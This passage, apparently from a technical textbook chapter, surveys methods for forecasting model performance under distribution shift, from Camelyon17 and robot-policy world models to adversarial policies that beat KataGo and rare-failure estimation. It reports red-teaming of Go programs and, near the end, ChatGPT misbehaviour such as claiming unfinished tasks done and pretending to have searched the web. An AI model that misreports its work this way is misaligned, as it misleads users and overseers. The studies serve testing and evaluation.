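Camelyon17 is the best-known case in which accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data do not fall on a useful line. The task is to decide whether a small image of tissue contains a tumour, and the new images come from a hospital that was not in the training data and prepares and scans its slides differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Agreement between models scattered as widely as accuracy, which would have warned a forecaster using the agreement method. That method's estimates were wrong by 5.5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 14 for the confidence methods.

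The theory of round clouds suggests one reason why the line can break. It predicts a line if the shift widens the clouds by the same proportion in every direction, but not if it changes their shape. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of random noise to the same photographs. Noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs left a fairly good line, which accounted for 93% of the variation between models. Noise that was equally strong in all directions changed the shape of the clouds, and the line accounted for only 44%.

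Pretraining can also move a model to a different line. On wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, but on satellite images both kinds followed the same one. So it is safer to fit the line to models with the same kind of training as the model being assessed.

The relation can even slope downwards, so that the models that score best in familiar conditions do worst in the new setting. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this, and that spurious features can cause it too. Suppose that defective parts at the arm's first factory usually arrived on blue trays, and that the second factory uses blue trays for everything. Networks that rely more on tray colour would score higher at the first factory and lower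 at the second, so choosing the network with the best score at the first would mean choosing the worst one for the move.

This appears to conflict with a theorem by Garg and colleagues, who proved that thresholded confidence still estimates accuracy correctly in a simple setting where only the strength of a spurious correlation changes. In that setting, the model is always less confident in its mistakes than in cases where the spurious feature points to the right answer. The confident mistakes on CelebA break this condition. In the same theoretical setting, the method also overestimates accuracy when the most clear-cut examples are missing from the new data.

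### Why the images cannot settle the question

Garg and colleagues proved that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in a new setting can be determined only if the familiar data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together fully determine how inputs relate to answers in that setting. Even two standard assumptions can give different accuracy estimates from the same photographs.

Suppose the arm's images come in two kinds, scratched-looking and clean-looking, and the arm rejects every scratched-looking part. At the old factory, 20 parts in a typical thousand are defective. The arm catches 18 of them and wrongly rejects 49 sound parts, so it is 94.9% accurate. At the new factory, it rejects 300 parts in every thousand.

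Under label shift, more parts are defective, perhaps because of a worn tool, but defective and sound parts each look as they did before. The arm still catches 90% of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. If it rejects 300 parts, about 294 of all the parts inspected are defective, and accuracy is about 94%. Under covariate shift, a scratched-looking part is as likely to be defective as it was before, which is about 27%. Most of the 300 rejected parts are therefore sound, and accuracy is about 78%. Both explanations fit the photographs equally well, so choosing between them requires finding out what changed at the factory.

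Concept shift, such as the customer's new rule about scratched parts, is an even worse case because the photographs don't change. Every method in this section would give the same accuracy estimate as before, no matter how many parts now went to the wrong bin.

### Forecasts before any new data arrive

Sometimes there are no photographs to analyse because the new factory hasn't opened. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs in how a network represents familiar images. The layers before the final one turn each image into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. The images of one class form a cloud in that space.

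Two properties of these clouds help predict performance on new classes. Effective dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which a cloud varies, counting mainly the variation that helps tell classes apart. Utility measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how efficiently the network has compressed the clouds to make them separable, and it approaches 0 when they collapse to single points. Low values of both forecast poor performance, even though a lower dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate. The proposed explanation is that an over-compressed network has kept a narrow set of features suited to its familiar classes and lost variation that would help with others.

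The researchers trained networks of several designs on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then froze each network and trained only a new final layer on different classes. Networks with similar accuracy on the original classes differed widely in accuracy on the new ones. The two markers predicted these differences much better than accuracy on the original classes did.

They also examined 20 published network designs, each available in an older version and a newer one with higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that whichever version both markers favoured would do better on nine other image datasets. The markers agreed for 14 designs, and the prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. In one pair, the newer version had higher ImageNet accuracy (80.9% against 78.0%) but a lower effective dimension (8.6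 against 11.1), and it was less accurate at recognising types of aircraft (26% against 43%). But eight of the 14 designs belong to a single family, so the 126 comparisons are far from independent. For one large network from another family, the markers were right on only one of the nine datasets.

The markers rank networks for a new task but don't predict each network's accuracy. Chou and colleagues found that the markers did not work for corrupted images of familiar classes, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a reliable one. The markers could help the arm's developer choose a pretrained network that will adapt well to new kinds of part, but they are not evidence of how well the current policy will perform in dim light.

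### Testing whether the loss is acceptable

A factory manager may need only good evidence that the arm is not much worse than before, rather than its exact accuracy. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this. The user chooses a margin m, the largest acceptable drop in accuracy. The developer uses familiar labelled images to fit a small model that takes 12 signals, such as the classifier's confidence and the gap between its top two answers, and estimates the probability that each answer is right. The test compares the average probability on the new images with the average on a separate familiar test set.

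The test assumes that accuracy has dropped by more than m, and approves the classifier only if it can reject that assumption at a chosen significance level, usually 5%. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive", which can mean either that accuracy has dropped too far or that there are too few images to tell.

With a margin of zero on satellite images, the filter never approved a classifier whose accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points, though it occasionally wrongly approved one with a smaller drop. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher on the new images, it approved the classifier at least 80% of the time. These results come from nearly 29,000 runs, but the runs reused 46 groups of images and three trained classifiers, so they are weaker evidence than that many independent runs would be.

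The 5% limit on false approvals holds only if the estimated probabilities are correct on average in both settings, or if the user corrects for the error. For example, if the margin is 5 points and the estimates overstate accuracy by 1 point on familiar images and 4 points on new ones, the corrected margin is 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 points. Measuring the error on new images requires labels for some of them. Pouget and colleagues also restrict the filter to covariate shift. Because the filter tests average accuracy, it could approve an arm that always fails on one rare part. Anyone who runs the test every week also has to correct for repeated testing.

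The few labels that the filter needs to be trustworthy also give a direct estimate of accuracy. If an inspector checks 200 randomly chosen parts and the arm's true accuracy is 85%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points. That is comparable to the error of the better label-free methods under favourable shifts, and it holds under any kind of shift, including a new rule from the customer. Unlabelled estimates are most useful when correct answers are slow or expensive to obtain, or when there are too many sites or models to check each one by hand.

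## Testing robot policies under generated changes of scene

Before the second factory opens, a forecaster has no photographs of it but can generate some. Image-editing software can make the lighting blue in a picture of the familiar bench, or add a person beside it, and the forecaster can check how the robot's policy responds. More recent systems generate a whole video of the robot working in the altered scene. In tests so far, both approaches have been fairly good at ranking changes by how much they harm the robot's performance, but worse at predicting how often it will succeed.

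### From an edited image to a success rate

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called RoboART. It requires the policy, its success rate in familiar conditions, and a set of camera images from those conditions.

1. Choose one factor, such as the colour of the table, and describe the change in words. An image-editing model applies it to images from the start of familiar episodes that the policy did not train on.
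2. Check the edits. The editor makes four versions of each image, and a vision-language model (a model that takes both pictures and text) picks the one that best matches the description. If none does, discard the image.
3. Feed each edited image to the policy and record its internal representation, the list of numbers it computes before choosing a movement. Measure how far this list is from those of the most similar familiar images.
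4. Using unedited images, set a distance threshold so that the share of images beyond it matches the policy's known failure rate.
5. Count the share of edited images beyond the threshold. The predicted success rate is one minus that share.

The distance in step 3 is the average of

1 − cos(φ(o), φ(o′))

over the k familiar images o′ closest to the edited image o, where φ is the policy's representation. Suppose the policy succeeds 65% of the time and there are 70 unedited images for setting the threshold. The rule in the paper puts the threshold at the 47th smallest distance, which leaves 23 images, or about a third, beyond it. If 80 of 100 images edited to show blue light are beyond the threshold, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%.

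Measuring distance in the policy's own representation matters because a large change to the image may have little effect on the policy. A person beside the table changes thousands of pixels, but a policy that has learned to ignore the surroundings will represent the scene in much the same way.

Steps 3 to 5 form an anomaly detector, a rule that flags inputs far from the system's reference data. Engineers usually run such detectors while a robot is working, but RoboART runs one in advance on generated images. The calculation resembles average thresholded confidence but uses distance instead of confidence. It similarly assumes that the number of flagged images matches the number of failures.

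### Five hundred trials on a real arm

Majumdar and colleagues trained two policies to grasp objects, using more than 3,000 demonstrations recorded under the same lighting on the same pink mat. The hybrid policy plans a path to a point near the object and then switches to fine movements, while the plain policy uses fine movements throughout. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 trials under familiar conditions. The team then made twelve changes, one at a time: red, green and blue light, red, green and blue mats, two bins, a laptop, a candle, a person close to the table, and a different table height. They ran at least 20 trials per change for each policy, over 500 in total.

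Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the robot's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would do far more harm. An engineer could easily have guessed the opposite, since the demonstrations had objects all over the table but nobody standing that close.

Across the twelve changes, the predicted success rate was wrong by an average of 10 percentage points for the hybrid policy and 19 for the plain one. The rank correlations between predicted and measured success were 0.8 and 0.7, respectively. Majumdar and colleagues say that errors of this size are roughly what noise would produce with 20 trials per condition. A success rate measured over 20 trials has a standard error of at most 11 percentage points, so a perfect forecast would miss the measured rate by at most about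 9 points on average. Their description therefore fits the hybrid policy, but the plain policy's error is about twice what noise alone would produce.

The error of 0.10 may also be optimistic, because it comes from the best of 15 combinations of settings that the paper reports for the hybrid policy. The settings are the number k of neighbours and the number of familiar images to compare with. Average errors ranged from 0.10 to 0.23 across the combinations, and a forecaster with no real trials in the new conditions would not know which combination to choose.

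The team also ran the detector on real photographs of the changed scenes. The average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with edited images, although each condition had only about 20 photographs. Better image editing alone may therefore not make the forecasts much more accurate, because distance from familiar images is an imperfect sign of failure.

RoboART's predictions can also guide data collection. For the hybrid policy, it predicted the worst performance under blue light, a blue mat and the new table height. The team recorded about an hour of demonstrations under each of these conditions and trained the policy further on a mixture of old and new data. Success rose two- to sevenfold under those three conditions, and two- to fivefold under the other light and mat colours, for which the team had collected no new data. The experiment did not include a policy given the same amount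 of data from randomly chosen conditions, so some of the gain may come from more varied data.

RoboART can't predict the effect of changes the camera doesn't show, such as a part that is heavier but looks the same. Its lighting edits change colours but don't move shadows, and an object added to both the overhead and wrist views may differ in shape or position between them. It also uses only the first image of each episode, so it can miss problems that begin when the gripper touches something.

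### Running the policy inside a video model

A video world model is a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's movement, so it can simulate a whole episode. The policy chooses a movement from the current image, the video model generates the next images, and the policy chooses again. A person or another model judges from the finished video whether the robot succeeded. Engineers call this a closed-loop test because each movement affects what the policy sees next.

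Conventional simulators calculate motion from the laws of physics, but someone has to build each object and set properties such as friction. In *Robotic Video World Models*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) note that these simulators struggle with soft objects such as cloth. Video models learn from recordings how such objects behave, but sometimes generate objects that appear, vanish or deform in impossible ways.

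*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, is the closest successor to RoboART. It adapts the video model Veo 2 to a two-armed robot. An image editor alters the overhead view, and a version of Veo generates the matching views from the other three cameras. The team tested four kinds of change: a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then rebuilt the altered scenes in the laboratory. The full study included more than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of the policy.

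For the version that did best in familiar scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce success the least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, though across only a handful of conditions. Predicted success rates were lower than real ones in both familiar and altered scenes.

The videos also gave clues to why the policy failed. The robot reached for a more familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl. In another generated scene, it touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block. The team reproduced this behaviour with props. A forecaster can learn about such a hazard from one video, even if the predicted success rates are wrong.

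In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) also automated the scoring. They ran eight policies from starting images in RoboArena, a benchmark of real robot trials, and generated 4,186 videos. GPT-4o scored each video from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with their scores on RoboArena's leaderboard. The comparison took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor, far less effort than running thousands of real trials.

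*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined what makes a video model useful for evaluating robot policies. The study used 324,000 short generated segments, chained into episodes of 20 to 30 segments, and had people compare the outcomes with real ones. A model could generate realistic-looking video and still be a poor evaluator. Models that began well often drifted within 40 seconds as errors accumulated, and the steadiness of the background was negatively correlated with the human scores (−0.45). A model that ignores the robot's movements and generates a frozen picture, for example, has a perfectly steady background. On tasks such as putting a banana in a basket, simulators entered in a public competition often overestimated the policies' success rates. The team's own simulator, also called GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real rates.

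### Why a high correlation is not enough

The correlations in these studies are Pearson correlations, which measure how close the points lie to some straight line. Like rank correlations, they don't show how far the predictions are from the truth. In this invented example, a simulator tests four policies for the sorting arm under the usual lamps and in dim light.

| Policy | Real, usual lamps | Simulated, usual lamps | Real, dim light | Simulated, dim light |
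|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 40% | 66% |
| B | 60% | 52% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 34% | 20% | 34% |
| D | 20% | 16% | 10% | 18% |

The correlation is exactly 1 under both lights, and the simulator always ranks the policies correctly. Under the usual lamps, it is off by only 7 points on average. But it predicts that policy A will lose 4 points in dim light, when the real loss is 40. Correcting the dim-light forecast with the relation measured under the usual lamps would make the forecast worse by raising it from 66% to about 76%.

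This pattern is plausible because a new condition is often a distribution shift for the video model as well as the policy. The video model may never have learned how a dark bench looks through a noisy camera, and so may generate images clearer than the real ones. Evidence that the video model works in familiar scenes therefore doesn't show that it works in altered ones.

In RoboWorld's test of extreme environments, Jeon and colleagues edited the starting images to show places such as a mine tunnel and a spacecraft, and the resulting scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary scenes, and nobody ran the policies in a real mine. The result shows that the simulated ranking stayed much the same when the background changed, which would be wrong if real mines favour different policies. The headline correlation of 0.989 doesn't test success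 rates either, because it compares a progress score with a leaderboard score. When the team used the share of successful videos instead, the correlation was 0.901.

Success rates measured in a video model can be far from the true rates, even on familiar tasks. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared two video models with a physics simulator, which stood in for reality, on eight policies. One video model's success rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator's, but were 12 to 18 percentage points too low for the three best policies, which succeeded 79% to 85% of the time in the simulator. PrimeSim's own model was off by an average of 2.8 points, so large errors aren't inevitable, but detecting them requires comparing the rates directly, because the correlation can be high even when the rates differ.

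*R2S-Eval* (2026) aims only to rank policies, by having a vision-language model compare videos of their behaviour. A ranking is enough for a developer to choose between two policies or decide which conditions to collect data in, but the decision to open the second factory depends on the success rate.

### How simulators hide and invent failures

Video models learn mostly from recordings of successful attempts, which can lead them to show a robot succeeding when it actually fails. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed a clean lift. Nothing in the video looked wrong, so a person watching it would have counted it as a success.

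This optimism is most harmful to forecasts of failure. *DreamTrue* (2026) fitted a line to the results of a standard video model, again with a physics simulator as the reference:

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087.

The line gives 91% at a true success rate of 90%, but 18% at a true rate of 10%, mostly because the model turned failed grasps into successful ones. After extra training to make the videos follow the robot's movements more closely, the average error fell from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

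*ProWorld* (2026) reduced overprediction of success by adding simulated failures to the training data. But a lower predicted success rate isn't an improvement if the model also underrates actions that succeed. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a model trained on altered replays that were all labelled as failures, although 580 of them had succeeded. The model overestimated success less, but it also gave low ratings to actions that really succeeded, and it separated success from failure much less well than a model trained with correct labels. A tester should therefore count both the real failures that the simulator shows as successes and the real successes that it shows as failures.

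When a generated scene breaks down, a policy can fail in the simulator at a task it could complete in reality. In RoboWorld's videos, objects sometimes fell apart or changed shape once the robot touched them, and a policy cannot place a part that has fallen apart. The progress score therefore gives partial credit for what the robot achieved before the breakdown. This improves the ranking of policies, but the score no longer estimates how often the robot finishes the job. Flawed images can also lead a good policy to make the wrong movement, because the policy uses those images to choose what to do next.

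The judge, GPT-4o, can also make mistakes. In about 100 videos that people also scored, its scores were about one point higher than theirs on the five-point scale, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved. If the judge is too lenient and the video model too pessimistic, their errors can partly cancel out and make the average score roughly correct. A change of scene that affects only one of them would change how much the errors cancel.

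Some tests leave out the policy's reactions. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 with real success for six policies, but its video model received the policy's full sequence of movements along with the first image. The test measured how well the model predicts the results of given movements, so it can't show whether a blue lamp would make the policy choose different movements.

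Even the ranking of robot policies can depend on how many steps a video model uses to generate each image. Many video models generate images by removing noise in several steps, and using fewer steps saves time. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the policy Octo scored higher than OpenVLA in some models limited to two steps, although OpenVLA did better on real robots.

### Correcting the simulator with real trials

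A small number of real trials in the new condition can correct a biased simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run many simulated scenes and repeat a random selection of them on the real robot. Their estimate is

real success ≈ average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result),

where the second average covers only the scenes tested both ways.

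Suppose the sorting arm succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated scenes in dim light. The developer then sets up 50 more scenes, each both in simulation and at the bench. The arm succeeds in 34 of them in simulation and 26 at the bench, so the correction is −8/50, or −16 percentage points, and the estimated real success rate is 54%.

The simulator reduces the number of real trials needed only if its results agree with the real ones scene by scene. If the simulated and real results differ in 10 of the 50 scenes, the estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 7 for the 50 real trials alone. Without the simulator, the developer would need about 67 real trials to get the same precision. Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials in their experiments with a physics-based simulator. They also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to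 help.

The method gives a confidence interval for the real success rate, even with a poor simulator, but only for the mix of scenes from which the real trials came. A correction measured under the usual lighting provides little evidence about dim light, so the developer has to run real trials in dim light too. Dim light is easy to recreate at the bench, but the developer should not stage a fire or put a person's hand under the gripper 50 times. An average over random scenes can also miss rare failures, so the developer needs to search for them deliberately.

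## Finding rare failures and estimating how often they will occur

Suppose the sorting arm puts all 3,000 parts in a final test into the right bins. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. This chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. After any large number n of trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with the same confidence that the arm fails less than once in a million parts would take about three million parts without a mistake.

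The limit holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose low sun struck the bench in 30 of the 3,000 trials. For those conditions alone, the upper limit is about 10%. If the second factory has low sun for 20% of working time, the arm's overall failure rate there could be about 2%, or twenty times the limit from the test. The trials also have to be independent. If all 3,000 parts came from one batch on one afternoon, the test provides very little evidence about how the arm will handle next month's batch.

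A failure that occurs in one of every 100,000 parts takes an average of 100,000 random trials to appear. Developers therefore also use directed search, in which a program chooses test conditions, measures how close the system comes to failing, and uses the result to choose conditions that bring it closer to failure.

### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

The best-known directed search for failures concerns Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and can capture a group by enclosing it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it explores possible continuations, and programmers measure this exploration in "visits". With 4,096 visits a move, it is much stronger than any human.

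Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights. It was trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

The first opponent the researchers trained won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. After the researchers added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early, this opponent lost all 1,000 games, so they trained another one.

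The second opponent found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then encloses the ring and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where KataGo needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training this opponent took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

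The opponent is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team studied the opponent's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's own estimates gave no useful warning. For most of a game it lost, it put its chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before the capture. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

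### Defences that stopped only the known attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games in positions with such rings. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained new opponents against each defence.

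| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | Win rate of an opponent trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these opponents used some variant of the ring. The variants look like the same trick to a human, and a novice can learn to avoid it. The defended programs learned to beat the variants they had trained on but did not recognise new ones. Another opponent used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

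The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new opponent that won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but in the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

The transformer's losses show that the convolutional network was not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play is probably another. A program that only plays copies of itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistake. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that combines the two designs, which lowered the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But that test used 24 games from the original attack, and the other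 defences had also done well against existing attacks.

KataGo's public training site has since added stronger networks, in March and April 2026, but it rates them by games between KataGo networks, which can't reveal a weakness that they all share. In July 2026, the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin had said beforehand that humans cannot beat such programs in an even game. A month later another champion, Ke Jie, said that deliberately senseless play now beats the best programs even when they start nine stones ahead (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). Ke described no new test and may have been retelling the earlier result. It would be unwise to assume that the newest networks are free of the weakness just because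 they are stronger.

Similar searches work on narrow technical systems. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a trained attacker looked for weak spots in a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Training the network further on the attacks cut successes at the main weak spot by 96%, but a newly trained attacker found another one. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes attackers that distort the sensor readings of a wind farm. In four of the adversarial cases, a controller that did very well with clean readings lost nearly all the extra power it had gained from steering the turbines.

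These results don't measure how often the systems fail in ordinary use. KataGo failed in 97% of games against an opponent built to cause the failure, but in close to none over years of ordinary play. A search finds a harmful condition but doesn't show how often it arises, and that frequency can change once people know about the weakness, as it did when Go players began to copy the ring attack.

### Searching for the most likely accident

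No one is trying to make the sorting arm drop parts, and engineers who test aircraft and cars are usually more concerned with bad luck than with an enemy. They developed adaptive stress testing for this purpose, first for systems that prevent mid-air collisions and later for driverless cars. It runs the system in a simulator where small random disturbances occur at every moment, such as sensor noise, a pilot's slow reaction or a pedestrian's change of pace. A search program chooses the disturbances. It scores well if the run ends in a collision, and loses points for every disturbance that would be unlikely in reality. In effect it looks for the sequence of disturbances d₁, d₂, … that ends in failure and has the largest value of

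Σ log p(dₜ),

where p(dₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t. The search therefore prefers a pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb to one who leaps in front of the car. An engineer can replay the result, find out why the system failed and correct it.

The search still can't tell us how often the system will crash, because it doesn't count the ways a crash can happen. Suppose the most likely collision it finds has a probability of one in a billion. If there are ten ways to crash, each with that probability, the overall rate is one in 100 million, and if there are a million ways, it is one in a thousand.

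Importance sampling estimates how often a system will fail. The tester simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real use, then weights each run by its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose a car ahead brakes hard on one trip in 10,000, and the driving system then crashes 5% of the time. Hard braking therefore leads to five crashes per million trips, so a tester would need ten million ordinary simulated trips to see about 50 crashes. If the car ahead instead brakes hard in half of 2,000 simulated trips, the tester also sees about 50. Each of these crashes is weighted by the real frequency of hard braking divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or five per million, with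 a standard error of about 14%.

That 14% error is misleadingly small because it covers only crashes that follow hard braking. Suppose the other 1,000 trips, which had no hard braking, also had no crashes. By the rule of three, the crash rate on such trips could still be as high as 0.3%, or 600 times the estimate, so the tester needs separate evidence, such as a long service record, that they are far safer. The estimate also depends on the figure of one trip in 10,000. If drivers brake hard ten times as often as that, the true crash rate from this cause is ten times higher, and the simulation would not reveal the error.

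### Extrapolating from near misses

Importance sampling works by causing many failures, which is harmless in a simulator but can be dangerous elsewhere. In 2025, Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed a method for language models that doesn't need any failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains how the method works and where it goes wrong.

The method requires a risk score that measures how close each test input came to causing a failure. For a language model, the score can be −log(−log p), where p is the probability of a harmful answer. Let S(τ) be the share of inputs that score above τ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for many systems the highest scores lie near a straight line,

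log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b.

The tester fits a and b to the highest scores, typically the top ten, and forecasts that the highest score among n future inputs will be −(log n + b) / a.

For the arm, the score could be the distance by which the gripper misses the centre of a part. Suppose the arm drops a part whenever it misses by more than 12 mm, which never happened in a test of 1,000 parts. In that test, it missed by more than 6 mm on ten parts and by more than 8 mm on one. The threshold rises by 2 mm each time the frequency falls tenfold, so the line predicts a miss of more than 10 mm once in 10,000 parts and more than 12 mm once in 100,000. In a factory that sorts a million parts a year, the arm would drop about ten a year.

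This forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data. If the errors follow a bell curve, large ones become rare faster than the line implies, and the forecast would be too high. Some other distributions have more extreme values, which would make it too low. The forecast also assumes that the test included the kinds of input that cause the worst scores. If one part in 5,000 is oily and the gripper misses it by 15 mm, a test of 1,000 parts has an 82% chance of including no oily part. After such a test, the arm would drop at least 20 times as many parts as forecast.

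Schwarzer and Niekum found errors of this kind on real data. They used chatbot users' prompts that had been labeled as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050.

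A better formula can't solve this if common inputs carry little information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the models. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, made a forecast from the test set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error on the deployment set. This training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In an early version, the forecast for a model guarding a password improved greatly, but the model's highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The final method blocks training signals that would raise a risk score.

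With that protection, the squared forecast error in the password task fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. The advantage was smaller in a task closer to what a narrow system does, in which a program had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. There the error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as from training the program to do the task better. When the researchers also corrected the forecasts with a formula fitted to past errors, the error fell by a factor of 52 with their method and 26 with ordinary training. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method reduced the error by a factor of about three.

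Both main tasks were artificial, and the researchers built them so that the original forecast would usually fail. The training data also has to include the rare inputs, so a developer who has never seen an oily part can't use this method to make failures on oily parts predictable.

### A forecast checked against real use

The methods so far begin with test inputs that someone has chosen or generated. A developer whose earlier model is already in service can also use the inputs that users send. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this approach at OpenAI to forecast how often new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

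1. Sample conversations at random from the previous model's recent traffic, after removing details that identify users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a separate language model check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task that it hasn't.
4. Use the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast.
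5. After release, run the same checks on the new model's real conversations.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four models between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. It later made the simulation more realistic and revised the forecasts, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

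For GPT-5.4, half of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the real rate, and 19 were within a factor of four. The exception was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the users' messages came from those conversations, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation was the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

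One baseline for judging the simulation's forecasts used OpenAI's existing safety tests, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 6 of the 9 categories where both gave an estimate. Across three releases, rates in those categories changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the existing tests did so in 7.

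The other baseline, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, was much harder to beat. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, and a statistical test found no overall advantage (p = 0.66). The published rates also show that the baseline's forecast was within a factor of about 1.5 half of the time and off by only about fivefold at worst. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in those categories, and nobody knows in advance which they will be. The simulation's real advantage over this baseline is that it can warn of a change.

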